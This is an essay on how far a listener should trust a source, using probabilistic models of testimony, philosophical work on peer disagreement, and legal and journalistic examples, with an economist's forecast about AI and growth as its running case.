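The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used one example to work out both sides of the dispute in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). Suppose a witness who lies one time in ten says that number 79 was drawn from an urn holding 1,000 numbers. If the witness, when lying, is equally likely to name any of the wrong numbers, the claim is 90 percent likely to be true. If the witness has an interest in 79 and would name it in one lie out of nine, the probability falls to 7.5 percent.

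Laplace then replaces the numbers with 999 black balls and one white one. The same witness, with no special interest, says that the white ball came out. His report is now less than 1 percent likely to be true, although drawing the white ball is exactly as improbable as drawing number 79 was. A witness who lies about a draw of some other number has 999 false numbers to choose from and will seldom pick 79, but one who lies about a black ball can only say "white".

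Price had missed this difference. He claimed that when a witness who is wrong one time in ten reports that a black ball was drawn, the odds are nine to one that it was, even if the heap held 99 white balls and one black. If the witness mistakes each colour for the other 10% of the time, the correct probability is 1 in 12. Earman concludes that neither Hume nor Price was right in general. For any witness who might lie or make a mistake, there is some story too improbable to believe on that witness's word, as the saying about Cato suggests. But for any story with a probability above zero, some possible witness could make it credible.

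According to Millican, Hume's maxim errs by comparing the improbability of the event with the chance of any false report, rather than the chance of a false report of that particular event. In the 10,000-ticket lottery, the chance that an unreliable witness is speaking and names ticket 4,271 is (1 − *r*) × *a*, or 0.00001. That is a tenth of the chance that the ticket won, so the listener should believe the report. With the bet, the chance of this false report rises to 0.05, so the listener should not believe it.

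Trust still depends on how *h* compares with *a*. The economist's denial was credible, since its prior probability of 0.1 was higher than the 0.05 chance of a false report, but it reduced trust somewhat because *a* was 0.5.

### What would an unreliable source have said?

The listener should ask how likely an unreliable source would be to make this exact claim. Suppose the listener asks the economist which industry will gain most from AI by 2030, and gives software a 30 percent chance and dairy farming 2 percent. Suppose also that half of all badly informed economists would say software, because everybody talks about it, and one in a hundred would say dairy farming. In the model with perfect and useless sources, the answer "software" lowers trust from 0.90 to 0.84, and "dairy farming" raises it to 0.95. The rise would be smaller in practice, because good economists also make mistakes, but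 a detailed and unfashionable answer still suggests that the economist isn't repeating what everyone else says.

Hume describes how fashionable claims spread. In a country town, if two young people of similar rank meet twice, the whole neighbourhood says they are engaged. People enjoy passing on such news and being the first to tell it, so the rumour is likely whether or not the two are engaged.

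Repeating a common mistake can also lower trust, even when the listener thought the claim was probably true. Someone who has never looked up the capital of Turkey will probably say Istanbul. If the listener thinks Istanbul is 60 percent likely to be right, but 80 percent of people who don't know would say it, the answer lowers trust from 0.90 to 0.87. Trust falls this way only if reliable people avoid the mistake, so an error about AI that most experts shared is little evidence about any one expert's reliability.

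A claim that goes against the speaker's interest has a low *a*, the reverse of the paid advocate's case. Suppose the economist worked for an AI company and still said that AI would have no measurable effect on growth. If only one in fifty unreliable economists in that job would say so, trust rises from 0.90 to 0.98.

Laplace used the effect of self-interest to answer Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite happiness is worth pursuing. He compared people who promise eternal happiness to a witness who gains by reporting that the highest number was drawn from an urn. The more numbers the urn holds, the less likely the highest is to be drawn, but a liar is just as tempted to name it. The promise therefore becomes less credible as fast as it becomes more attractive. The same reasoning applies to a founder who promises investors a thousandfold return instead of a tenfold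 one.

### Evidence the listener lacks

Sometimes a claim is surprising because the speaker knows something that the listener doesn't. Hume tells of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost, and says he "reasoned justly". But water does freeze, and people from colder countries had seen it. The prince should have been less sure of his *h*, which rested entirely on experience of a warm climate. Hume partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says that people in Sumatra who have never seen water in a Russian winter "cannot reasonably be positive" about what it does there.

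The trust formula assumes that a reliable economist knows whether AI will affect growth, but nobody knows that yet. A good economist who had read only the published forecasts would usually agree with them, and might deny any effect just 2 percent of the time. If good economists have only those forecasts, the denial lowers trust from 0.90 to 0.26, with *a* at 0.5. If they have all seen decisive evidence that the listener hasn't, such as unpublished company data, the chance that a good economist denies any effect rises to 10 percent, the same probability the listener gives the denial of being true. Trust then falls only to 0.64.

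If one good economist in five has seen such data, trust falls to 0.39. After the remark, the chance that this economist, if good, has seen the data rises too, from 20 to 56 percent. So a surprised listener has reason to suspect either private evidence or incompetence, and can often find out which by asking for reasons.

Listeners have less need to trust an expert when they can check the reasons for a claim themselves. IAI's *Carl Sagan was wrong*, an essay on the astronomer's slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, uses the surprising example that an ordinary breath contains, on average, about one molecule from Julius Caesar's last breath. A breath holds roughly 10²² molecules and the atmosphere roughly 10⁴⁴, so if the air has mixed thoroughly, the claim follows by simple multiplication, no matter who makes it.

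The economist might point out that the usual variation in growth would hide an effect as small as Acemoglu's estimate. If the listener checks this and raises *h* from 0.1 to 0.4, trust falls to 0.88 instead of 0.64. An explanation that merely sounds good shouldn't raise *h*, since a clever advocate can find one for almost anything.

A public stance that could harm the speaker is also evidence, mainly of honesty. Hume wanted witnesses to miracles to have enough reputation to lose "a great deal" if anyone caught them lying. Suppose the listener's 10 percent doubt about the economist is split equally between dishonesty and honest incompetence. A dishonest economist would deny AI's effects 90 percent of the time with nothing to lose, but only 10 percent of the time if it meant losing clients. An incompetent one would do so half the time in either case. If a reliable economist would be equally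 likely to make the remark in both cases, it lowers trust to 0.56 when the economist has nothing to lose and to 0.75 when it means losing clients. In the second case, five-sixths of the remaining doubt is about competence. Religious enthusiasts also make sacrifices for what they say, but Hume thought they often imagined what they reported.

### Cranks

Cranks also make detailed claims that hardly anyone else makes, and sometimes lose their careers over them. A listener who always took specific, unpopular claims as a good sign would end up trusting cranks.

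But much of the detail in a crank's claim has no bearing on trust. Suppose an inventor says that a machine with 17 magnets produces more energy than it uses. The number 17 is like a lottery number, because it is about as improbable in a true account as in an invented one. Whether the machine works is more like the colour of Laplace's ball. If the listener thinks there is one chance in a billion that it works, and one unreliable inventor in a hundred would claim it does, *h*/*a* is one in ten million. Trust of 0.9 then falls below one in a million.

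A generally unpopular claim may be fashionable in the speaker's own circle. Earman discusses the many Americans who believe that aliens have abducted them. In principle, enough independent witnesses can make any possible event nearly certain, as long as each is more likely to report it if it happened than if it didn't. Two witnesses can be enough, as in Laplace's example, where witnesses with reliabilities of 9/10 and 7/10 both say that number 2 was drawn from an urn of a hundred numbers. If they haven't colluded, the odds are more than 2,000 to 1 that they are right. But Earman doesn't believe the abductees, partly because their similar drawings of their captors suggest that they have seen the same television programmes. He also doubts that they meet even that minimal standard of reliability, but admits that this is a personal opinion that only empirical research could support.

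How the claim reached the listener also matters. In *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media*, Gwern quotes a calculation that something with a one-in-a-million chance of happening to a person each day will happen 250 times a day in a population of 250 million. Strange opinions also turn up often in a large population, and the strangest spread furthest. If a listener has followed an economist for years, *a* is the chance that this economist, if unreliable, would make the claim. But if the listener saw a stranger's post only because it was odd, the relevant chance is that somebody would write something like it, which is close to 1.

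Repeated improbable claims help identify a crank. *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* considers Henry, who tells one improbable story after another about unrelated events. Each story is evidence for only the event it describes, but every story is evidence that Henry is a liar. If a liar is twice as likely as an honest person to tell each story, trust falls from 0.90 to 0.82 after one story and to 0.22 after five. These figures hold only if the events are independent. If the economist makes five odd predictions that all follow from a single view about AI, the listener should count them as one improbable claim.

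## Whether a disputed claim may count against its source

In the calculations so far, the listener's trust in the economist fell because the listener's own opinion gave the claim about AI a probability of only 10 percent. But the economist presumably thinks the listener's view improbable, and could lower their trust in the listener by the same reasoning. Each would then trust the other less, although nobody had checked whether the claim was true. Philosophers have argued for about twenty years over whether a disagreement can count against the other party in this way.

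### Setting one's own reasoning aside

In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), Christensen calls the principle at stake Independence. Under this principle, when I decide how seriously to take someone's view on a question, I shouldn't rely on the reasoning behind my own view of that question. The principle is meant to rule out replies such as "She disagrees with me about this, but I'm right about it, so she's wrong and I can ignore her," which would let anyone dismiss every expert in a field.

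Independence, combined with two other premises, requires me to change my mind. The first is that how far I should move depends on how well informed the other person is and how likely they are to have reasoned correctly. The second is that if I have strong reason to think them my equal in both respects, I should stop being much more confident in my answer than in theirs. Independence prevents me from using the reasoning behind my answer to rate them lower. In Christensen's example, two friends with equally good records at splitting restaurant bills in their heads get different answers, $43 and $45. Even most opponents of the principle agree that the friend who got $43 should now think $45 about as likely.

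Elga (2007) argues for a similar conclusion in *Reflection and Disagreement* by showing what happens if we deny it. You and a friend, whom you consider an equally good judge, watch a horse race. You think horse A won, and your friend thinks horse B did. Suppose you were entitled to be 70 percent confident that you were right. The disagreement alone would then give you some evidence that you are the better judge. After a hundred such disagreements, you would be more than 99.9 percent sure that you had been right more often than your friend, even though neither of you had been told who won any of the races. Elga considers this absurd, even if you really were the better judge.

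Elga concludes that when you disagree with someone, you should be as confident that you are right as you would have been before thinking the question through, had you known that the two of you would disagree in these circumstances. If you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, and the day is hot, you may favour your own answer. Elga calls this rule the equal weight view, although it gives equal weight only to people you already considered equals. Under this rule, a listener who would have expected the economist to be right in six out of ten disagreements about AI and growth should now give the economist's claim a probability of 60 percent. Elga offers no method for estimating that proportion.

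Trust in the economist may still need to change, because one side of a yes-or-no dispute must be wrong. If trust starts as a beta(18,2) distribution and the economist has a 60 percent chance of being right, the claim counts as 0.6 of a success, and mean trust falls from 0.90 to 0.89. The listener should also lose some confidence in their own judgment.

The Bayesian calculation can also satisfy Independence if about one in ten of the claims to which the listener gives a 10 percent probability turn out to be true. Giving a claim that probability amounts to calling it false with a reliability of 0.9. The economist is equally reliable, which is why belief in the claim rose to exactly 0.50 in the model with degrees of reliability. If three in ten such claims turn out to be true, the listener should start from 0.3, and trust falls to 0.84 instead of 0.64 in the model with perfect and useless sources.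 If the listener does no better than chance on such questions, they should start from 0.5, and trust doesn't fall at all. Christensen draws much the same distinction, allowing people to use facts about their reasoning, such as how reliable their method is, but not the reasoning itself.

### When disagreements pile up

Kelly is a leading critic of the equal weight view (*Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence*, 2010). Christensen adapts one of Kelly's cases against Elga's argument. In a seminar, a graduate student in meteorology meets a stranger who seems sensible. They disagree about one claim, and the student becomes less sure of it. They then find that they disagree about two dozen more, most of them unrelated to each other. It seems reasonable for the student to conclude that the stranger is a poor meteorologist and to go back to believing the first claim.

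Christensen accepts this verdict and shows that it doesn't require the student to assume they were right about any of the claims. Suppose that 99 percent of almanacs are 98 percent accurate, and the other 1 percent, from a terrible publisher, are right only 1 percent of the time. I know that mine came from a good publisher, but I don't know where the stranger's came from. If the questions are yes-or-no and the errors are independent, one disagreement leaves my almanac with a 60 percent chance of being right on that question. It also lowers the accuracy I should expect from the stranger's almanac from 97 to 79 percent. After a second disagreement, the stranger's almanac has an 86 percent chance of being a bad one, and my confidence in my almanac's first answer rises from 60 to 93 percent.

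I can blame the stranger's almanac only because I know more about where mine came from. If I knew equally little about both, I should be equally suspicious of both, however often they disagreed. Similarly, a listener who disagrees with the economist about ten separate questions on AI has good evidence that one of them is a poor judge of AI. The listener needs other evidence of the listener's own competence, such as a record of checked forecasts about AI, to conclude that the economist is the poor judge.

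### Claims too absurd to take seriously

Elga admits that nobody should defer to a source no matter what it says. He will believe a weather forecaster who is confident that it will snow tomorrow, but if the forecaster is confident that it will rain eggplants, he will conclude that the forecaster is crazy.

Counting a disputed claim against its source seems to break the rule against using one's own opinion. Elga discusses a case of Christensen's in which two friends split the bill for a modest dinner, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. Elga replies that finding the other person's answer insane is one of the circumstances of the disagreement. Before doing any arithmetic, you would have said that if you ever found your friend's answer insane, you would probably be right. But if your friend finds your answer just as insane, and you have each been right about half the time in such disputes,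 you should consider both answers equally likely.

Jennifer Lackey and Ernest Sosa think such cases refute Independence. In a version that Christensen discusses, I work out the bill on paper and with a calculator, check it several times, and always get $43. My friend appears to have been just as careful and says $45. Most people feel I needn't change my mind much. Sosa argues that my only reason for thinking my friend made a mistake is that we disagree.

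Christensen replies that I have another reason. Two careful people who have checked their sums repeatedly almost never get different answers, so something odd must have happened. Perhaps one of us is joking, has taken drugs or only pretended to check. I can rule out most of these explanations for myself but not for my friend. I could have reasoned this way before seeing the bill, so the reasoning doesn't depend on the answer being $43. When we do the sum in our heads instead, the likely explanation is an ordinary slip, and I can't rule that out for myself.

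The economist's denial that AI will affect growth is more like a disagreement over mental arithmetic. Competent economists with the same data often reach very different estimates of AI's effects, so a disagreement doesn't suggest anything strange. If the economist had said that no company uses AI, the listener could reasonably suspect a joke or a misquotation, and should trust the economist much less if it was neither.

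Lord (2013), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, thinks Christensen's replies miss the point. Suppose letters still arrive at your flat for a former tenant called Adams, and Priscilla, who sorts the mail, believes that Adams lives there. You can dismiss her opinion because you know who lives in your own flat, which is also why you formed your own belief. Lord finds it bizarre that Independence allows you to say that you have more evidence than Priscilla, but not to say what it is.

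The example refutes the principle as Christensen words it. But Priscilla lacks your evidence, so Lord considers a weaker principle that applies only to people with the same evidence. Lord rejects this too, because a philosophy lecturer marking an exam is entitled to cite the sentence that shows a student has misread a passage. A still weaker version covers only people who also regard each other as equally good judges. Lord's counterexample is a roommate who has seen everything you have and still thinks Adams lives in the flat. Lord admits that this example will not persuade defenders of the principle. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers further counterexamples but endorses a revised version of Independence.

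Lord's examples are most relevant to the economist when the listener and the economist have different information. A listener who has read this year's growth forecasts, and knows that the economist hasn't, may use them to discount the economist's view. If both have read the forecasts and drawn different conclusions, the listener can't fairly treat their own interpretation as proof that the economist interprets forecasts badly.

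### Whether the evidence still counts

Kelly objects more generally that the equal weight view is based only on what people believe, not on the evidence they started with. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20 percent for some claim. One person correctly arrives at 20 percent and another, equally respected, at 80. If they split the difference, both end at 50, and the person who read the evidence correctly has moved as far as the one who didn't. Worse, if two people misread the same evidence and arrive at 70 and 90 percent, they can meet at 80 and regard that as reasonable. Kelly holds that a reasonable response depends on all the evidence, including the original evidence and the fact that others disagree about it.

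Christensen accepts that the two who settle on 80 percent are not being rational. They have responded properly to each other's opinions, but this doesn't undo their earlier mistake. The person who started at 80 percent in the first case had another reason to move, since the evidence never supported that figure. An outsider who had read the evidence correctly and then heard both opinions should end up below 50 percent.

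Kelly is right that the evidence matters, but people in a dispute usually can't tell which of them has read it correctly. Christensen compares them to someone in a drug trial who may have taken a pill that ruins their ability to do algebra without their noticing. That person should trust their answer less than usual, however clear the algebra seems. An outsider who works through the same problem doesn't have to take the pill into account.

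Christensen also has a good argument that Kelly's side must set some reasoning aside. If I have worked out a sum correctly, no other answer can be right, so my calculation, given full weight, would outweigh anything a friend could say. Yet nearly everyone agrees that I should become less sure of $43 when my friend gets $45. I can do that only by partly setting aside my own calculation, even though it is correct.

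How much reasoning the listener should set aside is still unclear. Brauer points out in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning* that "the reasoning behind your initial belief" could mean one episode of thinking or any reasoning of the same type. If it means one episode, the listener could work through the growth forecasts again and use the new result, but if it means any reasoning of that type, working through them again wouldn't help.

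### Disagreements about everything at once

Elga argues that the equal weight view doesn't require us to suspend judgment on every controversial question, even though intelligent people disagree about all of them. In his example, Ann and Beth are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. They have also discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants, and how important rights are in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions, so even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be right about it. If Beth has been wrong often enough on related questions, her disagreement should even make Ann more confident, which amounts to treating Beth as anti-reliable.

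One objection is that Ann is judging Beth by Ann's own answers to the related questions, and that she should set those aside too because Beth also disputes them. Elga replies that this would remove so much of Ann's moral and political outlook that she would have no definite opinion of Beth left. Ann might still know that Beth is good at mathematics, but she would also have to set aside her view on whether skill at mathematics is evidence of skill at ethics.

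Christensen doubts that Ann would have nothing left to judge Beth by, since she would still know that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. On Christensen's view, as a dispute widens, each side has less independent evidence about the other, and so gradually less reason to change its mind. To explain why, Christensen imagines a man in a foil hat who says that nearly everyone is deluded. If we had to revise our beliefs whenever we couldn't independently show that the person disagreeing with us was a worse judge, this man could make us doubt almost everything. Christensen suggests that we should revise them only to the extent that we have independent reason to think the other person is a good judge.

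Disputes about AI often cluster this way. A listener who disagrees with the economist about growth may also disagree about what current AI systems can do, how quickly companies will adopt them and whether they will speed up research. Elga would let the listener count these other disagreements against the economist. That is reasonable if the listener has checked some of the answers. Otherwise, the listener is using their own unchecked opinions to support another, and the economist could discount the listener's views in the same way. The economist's inflation record is evidence from outside the dispute, but its value depends on how well skill at forecasting inflation carries over to AI.

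### Counting a claim twice

Even if the listener's opinion is good evidence, they should use it only once. The surprising claim about AI lowers their trust in the economist, but they shouldn't then use that lower trust to discount the same claim again. The claim's new probability, calculated with Bayes' rule, already accounts for the chance that the economist is unreliable, so a second discount would count the listener's surprise twice. The table shows the effect of this double counting on a claim that started with a probability of 0.10.

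| Model and starting point | Trust before | Trust after | Correct belief in the claim | Belief after counting the claim twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect or useless, *a* = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Degrees of reliability, beta(18,2) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Degrees of reliability, beta(2,1) | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The mistake gets worse each time the listener counts the same remark again, even though the economist has said nothing new. In the model with perfect and useless sources, trust falls to 0.26 when the listener counts the remark twice and to 0.07 when they count it three times.

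In *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, the economists Hsiaw and Cheng call a version of this mistake pre-screening. A pre-screener first uses what an expert says to decide how credible the expert is, and only then uses that estimate to decide what to believe. They propose that this explains why people who disagree about economics, climate change or medicine often also disagree about which experts to trust. They predict that first impressions of an expert's credibility will have lasting effects, that it is hard to recover from trusting an expert too little, and that people who hear from experts in different orders will end up disagreeing about the facts.

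A small example in the model with perfect and useless sources shows how order can have this effect. A listener with no view about AI and growth trusts two economists at 0.6 each. The first says that AI will raise growth, and the listener becomes 80 percent confident that it will. The second says that it won't. The listener now thinks that unlikely, so they lower their trust in the second economist to 0.38. If they use this lower figure to weigh the second economist's statement and never reconsider their trust in the first, they end up 65 percent confident that AI will raise growth. Someone who hears the same economists in the opposite order and reasons the same way ends up 65 percent confident that it won't, and has more trust in the economist who said it won't. If they had considered both statements together, both listeners would have ended up at 50 percent, with trust of 0.38 in each economist.

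### Why the order of claims matters

The safest way to avoid such errors is joint updating, in which the listener goes back to the starting probabilities and considers everything the source has said at once, so the order of the reports can't matter. In step-by-step updating, the listener revises belief and trust after each report and keeps only the two new numbers. Merdes and colleagues explain that this goes wrong because the first report links trust and belief, even if they were independent at the start, and two separate numbers can't record that link. For example, if the economist is reliable, "no measurable effect" is probably true, and if the claim is false, the economist is probably unreliable.

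Suppose the economist says in January that AI will have no measurable effect, and in June that it will, with no new information in between. In the model with perfect and useless sources, a listener who updates step by step ends with trust of 0.54 and gives "no measurable effect" a probability of 0.31. If the statements came in the reverse order, both figures would be 0.16. A listener who updates on both statements together sees that they contradict each other, so in this model trust falls to zero and the probability returns to 0.10 in either order. The errors are much smaller in a model with degrees of reliability. Starting from beta(18,2), step-by-step updating gives a probability of 0.12 for one order and 0.10 for the other, while joint updating gives 0.10.

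Order can also matter when a source speaks about unrelated questions. Suppose a source with a short track record, represented by beta(2,1), makes two surprising claims, each with a prior probability of 0.10. The listener's belief in the first rises to 0.18. That claim also lowers trust in the source, so belief in the second rises only to 0.12. Updating on both claims together gives 0.12 for each, because the second claim is also a reason to doubt the first. A listener may therefore discount a claim because of other things the source has said, even later ones, but should not discount it a second time because of the claim itself.

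Merdes and colleagues point out that joint updating is hard to do in practice, because listeners can't know in advance what a source will say and would have to remember every report and redo the whole calculation each time. They also object that it doesn't really involve learning whom to trust. When all the reports concern one question, the listener's final belief depends on their initial trust in the source, and the updated trust has no further effect. This objection is weaker for an expert who speaks about many subjects, because what the economist says about one question can change how much the listener should trust their claims about another.

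### Does revising trust make beliefs more accurate?

In the simulations by Hahn and colleagues and Merdes and colleagues, agents with initial trust of about 0.66 heard ten reports from one source and updated their beliefs step by step. The researchers varied both the source's true reliability and how often the claim was true from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and ran each of the 441 combinations 1,000 times. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between an agent's final belief and the truth.

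Without background knowledge, agents gained hardly any accuracy by revising trust under either model of reliability, and the two models performed almost identically. Agents using either model also failed to detect consistent liars, because an agent that starts out trusting a source can judge it only by how consistent its reports are, and a consistent liar's reports are as consistent as an honest expert's.

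Fixed trust works well partly because a rough estimate of reliability is often enough. An agent with trust of two-thirds gives each report a likelihood ratio of 2. If a source says "true" eight times and "false" twice, the agent reaches odds of 64 to 1 that the claim is true. It can get the correct answer without knowing whether the source is right 70 or 90 percent of the time. Hahn and colleagues likewise found conditions in which agents that misjudged the quality of their evidence still formed accurate beliefs.

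Knowing in advance how often such claims were true mainly helped agents judge the source, and it could make their beliefs worse. When the sources were good and the claims were nearly always true or nearly always false, agents that used degrees of reliability relied so heavily on their expectations that they almost ignored what they heard, and they became less accurate than agents with fixed trust. A listener who is very sure about AI and has an excellent source runs the same risk.

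Merdes (2018), in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, concludes that the method can do better than a fixed guess if the background knowledge is accurate enough, but fails systematically in unfavourable conditions. The results therefore don't show that a listener should never revise trust, and sometimes there is no alternative. Jurors in a criminal trial, for example, usually have to judge a witness without any record of checked statements. The simulations covered only repeated reports on one question. They didn't test whether an odd remark about AI helps to predict errors about something else, and real experts seldom give ten independent answers to the same question.

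Outcome-based updating avoids the central problem because it doesn't depend on what the listener expected. In the simulations, an agent that knew each source's true reliability could learn even from liars. A listener who can consult a source's long track record is closer to that agent's position than one who has only an opinion about the latest claim.

### When everyone distrusts those who disagree

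Elga acknowledges that, in practice, the equal weight view means deferring most to people who already agree with us on related questions. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, by Weatherall and O'Connor, models a whole community doing something similar, even when the questions are unrelated.

Each agent in the model faces two unrelated problems, each with two possible actions, like two treatments a doctor might prescribe. Everyone knows that action A works half the time. Action B works slightly more often, but the agents don't know whether it is better or worse than A. They start with random degrees of belief about which is better. In every round, each agent tries the action it thinks is better several times on each problem, and everyone sees all the results. Only trials of B provide new information, so agents who think B is worse learn nothing from their own trials.

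The agents trust their own results completely but are less sure of results from agents with different beliefs. The model measures the distance between two agents, *d*, across both subjects at once. It is 0 if they agree exactly and 1.41 if they are certain of opposite answers on both. If *P*(*E*) is how likely an agent thought some result *E* before hearing about it, the agent's confidence that *E* really occurred, once another agent reports it, is

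$$P_{\text{new}}(E)=\max\{1-d\,m\,(1-P(E)),\;0\}$$

where *m* sets the strength of mistrust. When *d* × *m* equals 1, the formula gives back *P*(*E*), so the report has no effect. With *m* at 2, for example, an agent learns nothing from anyone at a distance of 0.5. Beyond that distance, agents in one version of the model treat a report as evidence against what it says, and in another they simply ignore it.

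Weatherall and O'Connor ran each combination of settings 1,024 times. If *m* is no more than about 0.71, even agents at the greatest possible distance can influence each other, and the group always reaches agreement, usually on the truth. As *m* rises, lasting disagreement becomes more common, and eventually it is practically certain on both subjects. Beliefs about the two subjects also become correlated, so an agent's belief about one helps predict its belief about the other. For every combination of settings, this correlation was higher than when agents judged each other on each subject separately. It tended to be strongest at moderate levels of mistrust, because very strong mistrust can split the group into four camps, one for each combination of beliefs.

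Accuracy generally fell as mistrust rose. In divided groups, the share of agents with false beliefs approached half. Agents who wrongly preferred A stopped testing B and distrusted the agents who were still testing it. However, a little mistrust, up to about 0.71, slightly increased the number of true beliefs, probably because slower learning kept the group from settling too early on a wrong answer.

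In another version, half the agents began certain of the truth about one subject and the other half began certain of the opposite, and neither group ever changed its mind. On a new subject, the two groups tended to form opposing views, and chance determined which group held which view. According to the paper, the fixed belief could equally well stand for a political party or some other identity.

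The model shows only that factions can form without a shared ideology or motivated reasoning. Finding out how many real factions formed this way would take evidence about people. The fall in accuracy also depends on the assumption that every agent reports its results honestly, which favours trust. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that when some agents deliberately spread false beliefs, distrust can protect the others. The economist's listener also has more reason to discount a claim than the agents do, because the agents share experimental results and the listener has heard only a conclusion.

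The result also depends on how the agents combine their disagreements on different subjects. In the model, disagreement about one subject adds to the distance between two agents and makes them trust each other less on both subjects. Weatherall and O'Connor suggest an alternative in which agents base trust on the subject they agree about most. Discussing more subjects could then never reduce their influence on each other, and might increase it.

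## How far distrust should spread to other subjects

Suppose the remark about AI has given the listener good reason to trust the economist less on AI. The listener still has to decide whether to trust the economist's next inflation forecast. Under an old courtroom maxim, the listener could reject the forecast along with the remark. A more recent argument from philosophy is that the remark shouldn't affect trust in the forecast, because expertise belongs to particular fields. The two rules differ on spillover, which is a change in trust on one subject caused by what a source said on another.

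### False in one thing, false in everything

The maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* is Latin for "false in one thing, false in everything". In seventeenth-century English trials, it required jurors to presume that a witness who had lied under oath was unreliable. By the early nineteenth century, English judges were telling jurors they could presume this but didn't have to.

Many courts that still use the maxim treat it as optional. Under Just Security's *Credibility of Witnesses* (2024), a draft of the jury instructions for Donald Trump's criminal trial in New York, jurors who find that a witness intentionally testified falsely about a material fact may disregard everything the witness said, or reject only the untruthful part and accept the rest. India's Supreme Court has gone further. According to Verdictum's *“Falsus In Uno, Falsus In Omnibus” Principle Doesn't Apply*, it has held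 that the maxim has no place in the country's criminal law and that judges must separate the true parts of testimony from the false.

American federal appeals courts disagree about the maxim, as two asylum cases show. Enying Li, from China, said police had beaten her for attending a church that met in private homes. As a separate ground for asylum, she said she had undergone a forced abortion. The immigration judge disbelieved the church story because of two inconsistencies. Li gave conflicting dates and reasons for getting her passport. She also said she hadn't been baptised because new members had to wait six to twelve months, but by her own account she had attended for nineteen. Neither inconsistency concerned the abortion, yet the immigration appeals board disbelieved her about that too.

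Writing for the Ninth Circuit majority in *Li v. Holder*, Bea (2013) upheld the board's decision. He reasoned that a witness can be mistaken and still be believable, but that someone who knowingly lies about one important matter is probably lying about others. He added that applicants could otherwise tell several stories and win asylum on whichever one contained no contradiction. A third judge dissented, objecting that the majority had created a new rule.

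Posner (2007), in *Kadia, Henry A. v. Mukasey, Michael*, had already called the maxim discredited. Henry Kadia said that the authorities in Cameroon had repeatedly arrested and tortured him for his politics. An immigration judge held it against him that, more than four years after one arrest, he dated it to 8 January in his testimony and 28 January in his written statement. The judge also suspected Kadia of forging a supporting affidavit because both it and Kadia's statement spelled "diehard" as "die heart", which Posner pointed out is a common spelling in Cameroon. Posner found that the judge had failed to distinguish material lies from innocent mistakes, trivial inconsistencies and harmless exaggerations. The judge had also left key points out of his questions and then treated Kadia's silence on them as a contradiction, so Posner sent the case back for a new hearing.

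Both cases fell under older rules. A later law, the REAL ID Act, lets immigration judges consider inaccuracies that aren't central to an applicant's claim. Posner doubted that this revives the maxim, because judges must still weigh all the circumstances.

The two opinions reach different results, but neither would let an innocent mistake discredit everything else a witness says. Thomas (1915) gave the reason a century earlier in the Alabama case *Bouie v. State*, holding that the falsehood must be wilful, because only then does it provide "an index to his whole character". It is harder to tell when an inconsistency shows that someone lied. Li's confusion over the passport dates could have been a slip of memory, in which case the maxim's rationale gives no reason to doubt her about the abortion. Her explanation about baptism is harder to excuse as a memory lapse.

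The maxim also applies only to claims that depend on the witness's word. Bea contrasted Li's case with that of another Chinese applicant, whose account of religious persecution a judge had not believed. She later said she feared punishment under China's one-child policy. Nobody disputed that she had two American-born children, so her earlier lack of credibility had no bearing on that fact. Similarly, when an economist publishes the data and code behind an inflation forecast, readers can check the calculation even if the economist has lied about something else.

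The maxim therefore gives the listener no reason to reject the inflation forecasts. The remark about AI is surprising, but nobody has shown that it is false, let alone that the economist knew it was.

### Gell-Mann amnesia

The novelist Michael Crichton applied the maxim to newspapers in his account of what he called Gell-Mann amnesia, quoted in *Gell-Mann amnesia and its opposite*. You read an article on a subject you know well and see that the journalist has got everything wrong, perhaps even reversing cause and effect. Then you turn the page and read the news about Palestine as if the rest of the paper were more accurate. Crichton had once discussed the effect with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, and admitted that he used the famous name to make the idea sound more important.

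The same post describes the reverse experience with a podcast. It was mostly right about statistics, which left the writer more inclined to believe it on other subjects. If errors in one subject should reduce trust in an expert's claims about others, accuracy should increase it.

Crichton's use of the maxim is questionable because the journalist in his example is ignorant, not lying. The person who wrote the bad physics article probably didn't write the one about Palestine either. The first article should lower trust in the second only if the two share a cause of error. Karnofsky suggests several in *Gell-Mann Earworms*: professional writers are rarely experts, everyone has biases, and most publications make money by being enjoyable to read, with only weak pressure to be accurate. These problems could affect every page of a newspaper. But a correspondent who has lived in the Middle East for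 ten years may know it far better than a general reporter knows physics. The physics article should therefore make readers doubt the Palestine article somewhat, but less than if the same person had written both.

### Experts outside their field

The case for confining distrust to one subject draws on *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018), which discusses experts who pass judgment in a field where they lack competence. For Ballantyne, competence requires enough evidence to answer the field's questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Linus Pauling had both in chemistry, for which he won a Nobel Prize, but he later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Researchers who tested these claims found no such effects.

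Ballantyne is mainly concerned with how little we should trust Pauling on medicine. But if expertise depends on the evidence and skills of a particular field, Pauling's mistake about vitamin C also gives us little reason to distrust his chemistry. By the same reasoning, an economist who is wrong about AI may be as good as ever at forecasting prices.

But the economist's remark is partly about economics. Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" if answering it takes evidence or skills from two or more fields. His examples include what caused the extinction that ended the Cretaceous period, which involves geology, climatology and several other sciences. Predicting how AI will affect growth requires knowing what AI systems will be able to do and how new technology raises output, and the economist is an expert only on the second. If the mistake was about how economies respond to change, it may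 well affect the inflation forecasts too, but a mistake about AI systems has little to do with inflation.

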